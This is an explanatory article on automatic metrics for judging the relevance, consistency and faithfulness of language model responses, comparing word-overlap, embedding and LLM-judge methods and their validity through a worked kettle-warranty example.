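# Automatic metrics for the relevance and consistency of language model responses, and their validity

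## What the metrics are meant to measure

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. Companies that build products on these models need to know whether the responses are good, but they have far more responses than people can read. An automatic metric scores a response without a human reader. Some metrics are short programs that count words or sentences. Others give the response to a second language model, along with instructions for grading it.

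Developers use the scores to choose between models and to check whether a live product has got worse. They also use them as rewards in training, where an algorithm adjusts a model so that its responses score higher. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, list much the same uses for language models as graders, and add labelling and generating data. If a score rises for the wrong reason, developers who rely on it choose or train the wrong model.

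Much of the trouble with these metrics starts with their names. "Relevance", "consistency" and "faithfulness" each have several meanings in the literature, and a response can easily have one property but lack a closely related one.

### Five answers about a kettle

Suppose a kettle manufacturer runs a support assistant and supplies it with the text of the warranty, which contains the line "This warranty excludes damage caused by limescale." A customer types: "Does my kettle's warranty cover limescale damage? Answer in one sentence." Five possible responses:

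1. "No, the warranty excludes damage caused by limescale."
2. "Limescale is a chalky deposit that hard water leaves in kettles, and regular descaling keeps it in check."
3. "Yes, the warranty covers limescale damage."
4. "I can't tell from what I have."
5. Three paragraphs on the length of the warranty, how to register and what the warranty excludes, with the correct answer halfway through the third.

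A response is topical, or on-topic, if it is about the same subject as the prompt, even if it doesn't answer the prompt. It is relevant if it addresses what the prompt asks, though a relevant response can be false. Instruction adherence means that the response meets the prompt's stated requirements for things like length, format or content, such as a customer's request for a one-sentence answer.

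Scope adherence means that an assistant with a single purpose answers requests within that purpose and declines others. Consistency is the absence of contradiction, but the term is vague unless one specifies whether it applies within a response, across the turns of a conversation, or between answers to equivalent prompts. Faithfulness means that a given source text, in this case the warranty, supports the claims in the response.

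| Response | Topical | Relevant | One sentence | Scope | Consistent within itself | Faithful to the warranty | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Talk about limescale | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Direct but false | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4. "I can't tell" | unclear | disputed | yes | unclear | yes | no claim to check | no claim to check |
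| 5. Correct but buried | yes | yes, less directly | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Response 2 is on-topic, true and the right length, but the customer still does not know whether to send the kettle back. Response 3 answers that question immediately but incorrectly.

All five responses are marked "yes" for consistency because none contradicts itself. But suppose the assistant gives response 1 to this customer and response 3 to another who asks, "Is limescale damage included in my kettle's warranty?" The two answers contradict each other, which can only be detected by comparing them. At least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. An assistant that gave response 3 to everyone would be perfectly consistent, whether or not the response was correct.

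The scope column is nearly as dull, since a warranty question is squarely within the assistant's purpose. It matters when a customer asks the kettle assistant for help with a tax return. A good answer would then be relevant and would break scope, while a polite refusal would keep to scope and leave the question unanswered. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, call this property "operational safety" and require both halves of it, accepting requests inside the domain and refusing those outside. Without the first half, an assistant that declined everything would get full marks. (The phrase "scope adherence" has another use: in *ScopeBench* (2026) it means that agents working on other people's live systems keep to the actions they have authority to take.)

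### One word, several scales

Research on search engines has long distinguished text that is about a subject from text that answers a question on it. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) has a language model grade a passage's "topicality" (whether it is about the same subject as the whole query) separately from its "exactness" (how precisely it answers the query). The final scale runs from 0 to 3. A passage that seems related to the query but does not answer it gets 1, and a passage with the answer hidden among extraneous material gets 2. On this scale, response 2 about the kettle would get 1 and response 5 would get 2.

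Other scales define relevance differently. *Guide-RAG* (2025), an evaluation of medical question answering on long COVID, defines it as providing information that relates to the question, and treats digression from the topic as the sign of irrelevance. This definition is close to topicality, and response 2 could count as relevant under it. In *SAD* (2026), where GPT-4.1 grades contributions to a debate from 1 to 5, a relevant contribution has to stay on the topic and also address it directly. A reader therefore can't tell from a middling score which of these two requirements the contribution fell short of.

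Definitions of relevance differ more sharply on how to score a reply such as "I can't tell from what I have". Under the instructions in *SCRIBE* (2025), which concerns an assistant for students, a reply is relevant if it attempts to answer the question, even when missing information prevents exact details. The judge must ignore accuracy. *WinSyn* (2026) scores relevance as the share of a response's statements that help to answer the question, and classes "I don't know" as trivially relevant. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, by contrast, describes a "response relevancy" metric that is supposed to penalise incomplete answers. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) treats openly admitting limits as the correct behaviour for a workplace agent asked a question that lacks context, so a relevance score that marks down such admissions penalises honesty when the information really is missing.

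Studies differ on whether extra material should lower a response's score. *SCRIBE* allows extra background as long as the response still clearly answers the core question. In *WinSyn*, the score of response 5 falls with every superfluous statement, even a true one. On the five-point scale in *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), made for replies to hateful messages, only replies with nothing redundant get the top mark. The same text can therefore earn full marks for "relevance" in one study and poor marks in another, so readers can't compare the average scores without first comparing the grading instructions.

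### Supported by the source, or true

The core meaning of faithfulness is fairly settled. *Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a sentence as faithful only if the source document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Response 2 is true, but it fails this test because the warranty contains nothing about hard water. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) marks each claim twice, once for whether it could come from the supplied text and once for whether it is correct. This gives four categories: correct use of the text, misuse of the text, correct outside knowledge (such as the remark about hard water), and false or unverifiable additions.

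*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) also divides supported claims into those the document states explicitly and those it only implies. For example, a warranty that excludes "mineral deposits" implies that limescale is excluded, even if it never uses the word. The paper divides unsupported claims into those that contradict the document and those that are fabricated.

A response can also be faithful but useless. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over company documents, describes a response that says evidence is missing when the question was answerable. Response 4 does this, since the warranty contains the exclusion.

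How much does the difference between "supported" and "true" matter in numbers? Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured it. They took 300 general-knowledge questions with short reference answers and had three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answer each one. They then compared two rules for flagging an answer as a hallucination:

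- the faithfulness rule flags an answer if the reference fails to support any one of its claims;
- the factual-correctness rule flags it only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and false.

The rules give the same result for a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but they differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the short reference omits. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement), was 0.808.

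When GPT-5.4 judged Llama's answers with a prompt based on the faithfulness rule, its kappa with the human labels was only 0.306. It flagged 110 answers that the annotator had accepted and missed one that the annotator had rejected. With a prompt based on factual correctness, its kappa on the same answers rose to 0.779. On Mistral's answers, it rose from 0.021 to 0.619. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on Llama's answers rose only from 0.712 to 0.764 with the same two prompts, so two strong judges applied the first prompt very differently.

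The prompts also differed in length and structure, which might have explained the gain, so Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini. A more structured faithfulness prompt brought no detectable improvement, and a terse correctness prompt did no worse than the full one. The short references surely explain part of the effect's size, because they leave out a lot of true material. Faithfulness can still be the right target. A kettle manufacturer, for example, may well want replies to contain only what is in the warranty, and should then deliberately use the stricter rule.

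"Faithfulness" has a second sense, unrelated to source texts, in work on models that write out their reasoning before answering. There it means that the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

### The families of metric

Text comparison measures how closely a response resembles another text, either by the words they share or by the distance between their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts used in similar ways have embeddings that are close together. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a response or choose the better of two. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for one prompt, each marked met or not met. A program check is ordinary code that tests a countable requirement, such as the number of sentences.

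A rubric needs a verifier to apply it. A program can check the countable criteria, and an LLM judge can check the rest. Whatever it measures, a metric can be reference-based, comparing the response with one or more reference answers written beforehand, or reference-free, using only the prompt and the response.

Each family of metrics can misjudge the kettle responses in a different way. A program that counts sentences passes response 2. If the reference answer is "No, the warranty does not cover limescale damage", then response 3, "Yes, the warranty covers limescale damage", shares most of its words but means the opposite. Embeddings do not reliably distinguish the two. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review that sentences with opposite meanings, one of them containing a "not", can have similar representations. An LLM judge can in principle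 catch the difference, but it costs more and is sensitive to wording, as the GPT-5.4 result shows.

### Checking a metric against people

Researchers usually test a metric by having people rate a sample of responses and checking whether the metric's scores agree with theirs. Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) did this in *What Makes a Good Response?*, although their responses came from people in research interviews, not from language models. Three annotators with experience of analysing interviews rated 100 excerpts on eight qualities, including the reply's relevance to the interviewer's question, which they scored from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same excerpts, given the same information.

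SummEval, a widely used benchmark of machine-written summaries, includes ratings from experts and crowd workers on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. Its "consistency" means faithfulness, or agreement between the summary and the source article. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts and crowd workers differ on whether these are four qualities or one. The halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences the ratings of the others, may partly explain the difference.

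Both LLM judges and human raters show a halo effect, in which their impression of one quality influences their scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve LLM judges, including Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B, with pairs of human raters on two sets of essays, and no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible human rater. Studies also give LLM judges different instructions. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues found that studies testing LLM judges on SummEval replaced its 1–5 scale with scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, and sometimes replaced its definitions with their own.

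Once both sets of scores exist, a handful of statistics summarise how well they match. Suppose a person rates the five kettle responses for relevance from 1 to 5, and some metric scores them from 0 to 1:

| Response | Person | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | 5 | 0.90 |
| 2. Talk about limescale | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3. Direct but false | 4 | 0.85 |
| 4. "I can't tell" | 2 | 0.20 |
| 5. Correct but buried | 3 | 0.80 |

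Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Here it is 0.59. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores. The metric ranks the top three responses in the same order as the person and swaps the bottom two, which gives 0.90. That higher figure doesn't reflect the metric's score of 0.70 for the response the person liked least.

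For yes-or-no labels, simple agreement flatters a metric, because two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Count a response as relevant if the person gave it at least 3, or if the metric gave it at least 0.5. The two then agree on four responses out of five, or 0.80. The person marked 60% as relevant and the metric 80%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

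κ = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

Krippendorff's alpha similarly compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It also handles more than two raters and missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. For these yes-or-no labels, alpha is 0.57.

Cohen's d instead measures how far apart two groups of scores lie. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within the groups. The three responses the person counted as relevant average 0.85 on the metric, the other two average 0.45, and d is about 1.9. That is a very large gap by the usual conventions, but five responses are far too few to conclude anything from.

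In the interview study, the three annotators' ratings of relevance to the question had an alpha of 0.602. Of the eight qualities, only clarity produced less agreement among them. Alpha between GPT-5.4 and the median of the annotators' ratings was 0.764, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0.586. GPT-5.4's higher figure does not show that it rates better than a person, because a median of three ratings is steadier than any one of them.

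Agreement figures also depend on whether they compare scores on single responses (response-level agreement) or the average scores of whole models or systems (system-level agreement). System-level agreement is often much higher because averaging cancels many individual mistakes. Farzi and Dietz, summarizing earlier work in which LLM judges graded search results, report rank correlations above 0.9 for the ordering of systems (Kendall's tau, which counts pairs in the right order) but a kappa of about 0.40 on individual labels. Such a metric may be good enough to choose between two models and still be a poor basis for blocking a single reply.

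### Validity and reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement, and validity is the degree to which it reflects the property it is used to measure. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from educational testing, where an observed score is the true score plus an error. Random errors make a score unreliable because they vary between repetitions, though they cancel out over many of them. Systematic errors make a score invalid because they shift it in the same direction every time.

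The theory expresses reliability as a share of variance:

reliability = 1 − (variance of the random error / variance of the observed scores)

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. Nobody can observe the error directly, so Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating reliability by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the results. Word overlap passes this test automatically, but an LLM judge may not. Rewording the judge's prompt is a harsher test. When Ivey and colleagues tried two rewordings with GPT-5.4, its average alpha with the annotators across all eight qualities fell from 0.74 to 0.71 with one and 0.67 with the other.

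Low reliability limits validity, since a score that is mostly noise cannot track what it is meant to measure. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is consistent but does not measure temperature. The study tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, using two kinds of small edit. When an edit left the correct verdict unchanged, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit changed the correct verdict, they changed theirs only 31.9% of the time. Scoring the same claims repeatedly would not have revealed this problem, though the results do not show whether judges also miss changes in relevance.

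A stronger judge does not necessarily fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of several models working together that was meant to count false assertions. But the judge was asked to find any statement incompatible with the facts, so when a model reported a teammate's mistake, the mistake was counted against the model that reported it. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way.

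Unreliable and invalid scores need different fixes. Averaging several runs of a judge reduces random error but not systematic error. An invalid score may still be worth keeping under another name, as *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out for measures of bias. For example, a "relevance" score that gives response 2 a high mark on every run is reliable but not a valid measure of relevance, though it might detect off-topic replies reasonably well.

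## How relevance is scored

The older relevance scores are reference-based, and the newer ones are reference-free. All of them can be tested on the five kettle responses. The customer's prompt is "Does my kettle's warranty cover limescale damage? Answer in one sentence", and the reference answer is "No, the warranty does not cover limescale damage." Word counts on these sentences are exact, but kettle scores that depend on an embedding or a judge are invented to show the arithmetic.

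### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe both in terms of two ratios:

precision = the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference

recall = the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the response

BLEU uses precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed it for machine translation, as a cheap substitute for human evaluations that could take months. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so a response gains nothing by repeating "warranty". The program adds up the matches over a whole test set, computes the precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean. It then multiplies by a brevity penalty (BP):

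BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the response is at least as long as the reference. When the response is shorter, BP is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response.

ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, uses recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L counts the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. On four of the kettle responses, the counts are:

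| Response | Word precision | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 2. Talk about limescale | 1/18 = 0.06 | 1/8 = 0.13 | 0 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| 3. Direct but false | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 4. "I can't tell" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L give the correct answer and the false one the same score. BLEU gives both 0 on this example because neither shares a run of four words with the reference. If BLEU counts only single words and word pairs, the false answer scores 0.52 and the correct one 0.42 before the brevity penalty. The penalty lowers the false answer's score to 0.37, but only because that answer is two words shorter than the reference. Response 5 is three paragraphs long and would probably contain nearly every word of the reference, so its recall would be close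 to 1 and its precision close to 0.

METEOR, a relative of both, also matches words that share a stem or are synonyms. This helps with paraphrase but makes the result worse here, because once "covers" matches "cover", response 3 has the same word recall as response 1 and a higher precision (5/6 against 5/8).

Word overlap also gives low scores to good answers that are worded differently from the reference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Microsoft still offers METEOR among its evaluation tools, but classifies it as "textual similarity" and has a separate judge for relevance. That classification seems right, because word overlap tracks relevance only if the reference happens to be worded the way a relevant answer would be.

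### Matching words by their embeddings

BERTScore was meant to fix the paraphrase problem. It replaces exact matches with similarities between embeddings, one for each word or piece of a word. The embeddings are contextual, meaning that the same word gets a different list of numbers in different sentences. Zhang and colleagues used a model called RoBERTa-large for English. The calculation pairs every word in the reference with the most similar word in the response and averages those similarities, which gives recall. Doing the same in the other direction gives precision, and the usual final score combines the two:

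F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With illustrative similarities, the recall half might look like this for the correct and the false answer:

| Reference word | Closest in response 1 | Similarity | Closest in response 3 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.95 | yes | 0.80 |
| the | the | 0.95 | the | 0.95 |
| warranty | warranty | 0.95 | warranty | 0.95 |
| does | excludes | 0.70 | covers | 0.70 |
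| not | no | 0.75 | covers | 0.65 |
| cover | excludes | 0.75 | covers | 0.93 |
| limescale | limescale | 0.92 | limescale | 0.96 |
| damage | damage | 0.94 | damage | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.86 | | 0.86 |

The formula does not penalize a reversed meaning more than a change of phrasing. The false answer scores slightly lower because of "no" and "not", and the correct answer loses about as much for saying "excludes" instead of "does not cover".

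An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. Suppose half the references in a support test set contain "not" and one in a hundred contains "limescale". With natural logarithms, "limescale" gets a weight of 4.6 and "not" gets 0.69, so the weighting further reduces the influence of "not", even though that word decides what the answer means.

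Raw BERTScores also bunch together in a narrow band, which makes them hard to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average score of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences for each language and model. They call this baseline b and rescale each score:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

If b were 0.80, a score of 0.86 would become 0.30. The ranking of the responses would stay the same, but the score would look much less impressive. Similarly, a high score from any metric that uses embeddings means little unless you know what unrelated texts score.

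BERTScore's trouble with negation does not seem limited to the kettle example. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (2026), Mehta, Ojo and Curry had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite reference answers in several ways and kept 500 examples after checking them by hand. They then measured how often a metric scores a rewrite that preserves the meaning above one that changes it, where 0.5 is chance. On rewrites involving negation, BERTScore precision reached 0.381 and recall 0.297, so both got the order wrong more often than right. An LLM judge (the model is not identified in the results) reached 0.695 on the same rewrites. The 500 examples cover eight kinds of rewrite, so each figure rests on fairly few cases, but the direction is what one would expect from BERTScore's formula.

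### One embedding for the whole text

A cheaper approach gives each text a single embedding and compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine of the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The cosine can range from −1 to 1 and depends only on the embeddings' directions, because the formula divides by their magnitudes.

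*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made it practical to compare sentences by their embeddings. The earlier BERT model had to process both sentences of a pair together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT embeds each sentence once, which reduces the search to about five seconds.

A developer who has a reference answer can score a response by its similarity to that answer. This method has the same trouble with opposites, and it also handles numbers poorly. In the test by Mehta and colleagues, a similarity measure of this kind scored 0.111 on rewrites with changed numbers, far below chance. A response that says a two-year warranty lasts three years might therefore lose almost no points.

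The simplest score that needs no reference is the cosine similarity between the response and the prompt. Its flaw is that it mostly measures whether the two are on the same topic. A response that repeats the prompt word for word gets the highest possible score, 1. Response 3 comes close, since "the warranty covers limescale damage" is nearly the customer's question turned into a statement. A plain "No" would answer the customer but score low, because it shares very little with the prompt. Illustrative cosines might be 0.85 for response 3, 0.80 for response 1, 0.60 for response 2 and 0.20 for "No".

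Another option is to train a model on examples of replies that follow from a conversation and replies that don't. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalScore*, did this with RoBERTa. Their first classifier estimates the probability that a reply depends on a given earlier utterance, and the calculation keeps the utterances for which this exceeds 0.5. A second classifier looks at pairs of the remaining utterances and estimates whether the reply still depends on one when the other is known. The score is the mean of two averages:

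CausalScore = ½ × (average probability from the first classifier + average probability from the second)

Suppose a customer has written "My kettle is full of limescale" and then "Is that under warranty?" If the first classifier gives a reply 0.9 and 0.7 for these utterances, and the second classifier's scores average 0.6, the overall score is ½ × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7. However, Feng and colleagues took the first classifier's negative examples at random from other conversations, which would usually be about something else. A model can learn to reject such examples by checking only the subject, so it might well accept response 2, which is on-topic but doesn't answer the question.

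### Working back from the answer to the question

Ragas is a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve documents before answering, a set-up known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, call an answer relevant if it addresses the question directly and appropriately. They leave factual accuracy out deliberately, but want incomplete or redundant answers to lose marks. Their method avoids comparing a question with an answer:

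1. A language model reads the response, without the prompt, and writes a question that the response would answer. It does this n times.
2. An embedding model turns the real question q and each generated question qᵢ into embeddings.
3. The score is the average cosine between the real question and the generated ones.

AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

The idea is that someone should be able to recover the question from an answer that fits it. Es and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k to write the questions and text-embedding-ada-002 to embed them, and tested the scores against the choices of two annotators. Ragas' current documentation, *Response Relevancy*, gives the same formula, and the metric now generates three questions by default. The documentation's example uses GPT-4o mini and text-embedding-3-small.

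| Response | A question the model might write | Average cosine (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | Does the warranty cover limescale damage? | 0.92 |
| 2. Talk about limescale | What is limescale, and how do you control it? | 0.60 |
| 3. Direct but false | Does the warranty cover limescale damage? | 0.92 |
| 4. "I can't tell" | Do you know the answer? | 0.25 |
| 5. Correct but buried | What are the terms of the kettle's warranty? | 0.70 |

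Responses 1 and 3 lead to the same question, so they get the same score. A yes-or-no question doesn't contain its own answer, so generating the question removes the difference between "covers" and "excludes". This is by design, since the method isn't supposed to measure truth.

Other consequences are harder to defend. The response "No" is perfectly relevant, but a model given only "No" has almost nothing from which to guess the question. "The warranty contains a clause about limescale damage" doesn't tell the customer anything useful, yet a model could easily turn it into "Does the warranty cover limescale damage?" and earn it a high score. The customer's prompt also includes "Answer in one sentence", which no response would lead the model to write, so even an ideal answer is likely to score below 1. In an example from the Ragas documentation, a good answer to "When was the first super bowl?"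 that gives only the date scores 0.917.

In principle, incomplete answers score lower. In the documentation's example, a question asks where France is and what its capital is. From the answer "France is in western Europe", the model would write three questions about location and none about the capital, which lowers their similarity to the original question. The size of the drop depends on the embedding model. The three questions and the original are all still about France, and the formula, unlike the rescaled BERTScore, does not correct for the similarity between unrelated questions.

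The 2023 paper doesn't treat evasive answers such as response 4 differently from other answers, but later versions do. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which reimplements the Ragas logic, has the model flag noncommittal answers while it writes the questions, and sets the score to 0 if the model flags the answer in every generation. The step-by-step description on the Ragas page doesn't include this rule. Under the rule, response 4's score falls from about 0.25 to 0, even if the warranty text is missing and the reply is honest. In AutoRAG-Research's version, if the model flags the answer in only two of three generations, the ordinary average stands, so the score could jump between runs.

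### Counting the relevant statements

DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, has a metric with almost the same name and a quite different formula. In the default mode described in DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy*, a language model (GPT-5.4 unless the developer picks another) first splits the response into statements. The same model then decides for each one whether it is relevant to the prompt:

answer relevancy = relevant statements / all statements

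Responses 1 and 3 each consist of one relevant statement and score 1. The documentation warns that a high score doesn't mean the answer is true. Suppose the model extracts twelve statements from response 5 and judges two of them relevant, that the warranty has exclusions and that limescale damage is one of them. The score is 2/12, or 0.17, below the default pass mark of 0.5. Preamble and caveats lower the score in the same way, even when useful.

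The score for Response 2 depends on which definition of "relevant" the judge model uses. The response contains two statements, one about what limescale is and one about descaling. If "relevant" means "helps to answer the question", neither statement counts and the score is 0, but if it means "on the same subject", both count and the score is 1. Splitting up the response makes the judge's reasoning easier to inspect, but doesn't settle which definition the judge should use.

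The formula does not account for what a response leaves out. "France is in western Europe" is a single relevant statement, so it scores 1, although it answers only half the question. Relevant statements can also raise the score even if they add nothing new. If response 5 restated the exclusion ten more times and the model counted every repeat, its score would rise to 12/22, or 0.55, and it would pass.

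DeepEval now has two other ways of calculating the same metric. In the hybrid mode, a separate model called Jev decides whether each statement is relevant. A probability above 0.65 counts as relevant, one below 0.35 as irrelevant, and anything in between as borderline. In the other mode, Jev reads the whole prompt and response without splitting them and answers three questions: whether every statement is relevant, whether the response directly addresses what the prompt asks, and how much of the response is relevant. The first answer counts double in the average. For response 5, illustrative answers of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.20 give

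(2 × 0.05 + 0.70 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.25

That is close to the default mode's 0.17, but the calculation is completely different. Because three modes share one name, a developer who compares this month's scores with last year's has to check the mode as well as the model.

### Asking a judge directly

Many tools skip the intermediate steps and simply ask a language model how relevant the response is. They differ in what they ask.

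LlamaIndex's *Answer Relevancy and Context Relevancy Evaluations* has the judge answer whether the response matches the subject of the query and whether it attempts to address the query's focus or perspective on that subject. Each "yes" is worth one point, and the total is divided by two. The first question tests topicality and the second tests something close to relevance, which is a sensible separation. Response 2 should get 0.5, while responses 1, 3 and 5 should get 1, because the second question only requires an attempt.

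Adding the points together hides some of that separation, and the judge may make little use of it anyway. In LlamaIndex's example, gpt-3.5-turbo judged 276 answers, giving 250 full marks and 21 zero. Only five got 0.5, the score for an answer that is on topic but misses the point. The average was 0.915. GPT-3.5 is an old judge and a current one might use the middle value more, but when over 90% of answers get the maximum, the score does little to distinguish good systems from each other.

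Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* recommends grading answers pass or fail rather than on a five-point scale, because nobody has a clear rule for the difference between a 3 and a 4. Its prompt instructs the judge, GPT-4.1, to ignore style, length and factual correctness. An answer fails if it addresses a related but different question, or only part of a question with several parts. Refusals and "I don't know" also fail, even when refusing was appropriate, but the judge records them under a separate label. This looks like the best available treatment of response 4, because the relevance score goes down and the developer can see why.

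Microsoft's evaluation library for the .NET platform uses the five grades. The judge prompt in Microsoft's *RelevanceEvaluator.cs* defines them roughly as follows:

- 1: off-topic, with no attempt to answer;
- 2: an attempt to answer, but with incorrect information;
- 3: an answer that leaves out essential details;
- 4: an accurate and complete answer with nothing extraneous;
- 5: an accurate and complete answer with further insight or elaboration.

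This scale combines three properties. Topicality separates a 1 from a 2, truth separates a 2 from a 3, and completeness separates a 3 from a 4. Response 2 has no obvious grade because it is on-topic and true but makes no attempt to answer. A judge would probably give it a 1.

A deeper problem with the grade for false answers is that the judge receives only the query and the response, with no source text. One example of a grade of 2 is "The merger was finalized on April 10th", in reply to a question about when a merger took place, but the prompt doesn't include the correct date. In the kettle example, a judge that hasn't seen the warranty can't know that response 3 is false, and would probably give it a 4, the same as response 1. The score is meant to cover accuracy, but the judge can assess accuracy only where it already knows the facts. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform,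 *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, likewise defines relevance as accuracy, completeness and direct relevance, and requires only the query and the response.

The top grade favors longer, or at least more elaborate, responses. Response 5 explains how long the warranty lasts and what else it excludes. A judge could treat this as extra insight and give the response a 5, above the short, correct answer the customer asked for. Microsoft notes in its code that it tuned the prompt for GPT-4o and that results can be especially poor with small models.

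### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge that returns whole numbers produces many ties. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found that one grade, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates. Judges also tend to return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Their method gives the judge a description of the task and the criterion, and has it write its own list of evaluation steps. The judge then reads the steps along with the text and fills in a score. The last part of the method looks behind that score. Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including each of the five digits, and G-Eval averages the grades using those probabilities:

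score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Take illustrative probabilities for two of the kettle responses:

| Response | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely grade | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and short | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| 5. Correct but buried | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.45 |

The two responses tie under a plain rating, but response 1 scores higher under the weighted one. When Liu and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4, its interface didn't provide the probabilities, so they asked for the score 20 times and used how often each score came up instead.

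Implementations differ in small ways that change the score. *G-EVAL* defines the score on the original scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) first rescales the five probabilities to add up to 1, in case the judge gave some probability to text other than a digit, and then divides the resulting score by 5. It describes the result as a score from 0 to 1, but the lowest possible score is 0.2.

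*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that behave harmfully after narrow training, uses the same kind of weighting with GPT-4o and a scale from 0 to 100. Its "coherency" score covers clarity and structure as well as relevance, and the researchers use it to filter out nonsensical and off-topic responses. In the paper's example, a judge that gives 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40 produces a score of 34. The formula as printed doesn't rescale the probabilities, so if a tenth of the judge's probability went to something other than a number, the same response would score 30.6.

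Averaging also hides how the judge's probabilities are spread across the grades. Suppose the response is "I can't tell from what I have", and the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to grade 1, because the response doesn't answer the question, and 0.5 to grade 5, because it is honest. The weighted score is 3. A response that the judge rates as mediocre, with nearly all the probability on grade 3, also scores about 3, though a developer would want to treat the two cases differently.

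Some parts of G-Eval may not be worth including. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023) reports that the evaluation steps the model writes for itself don't always bring scores closer to human ratings, but that asking ChatGPT to explain its rating, instead of returning only a number, consistently does. Microsoft's prompt asks for reasoning and an explanation before the score. This probably reduces the benefit of weighting, because a judge that has just written "the response omits essential details" is likely to put almost all its probability on one grade. Neither the explanation nor the weighting changes what the judge looks for.

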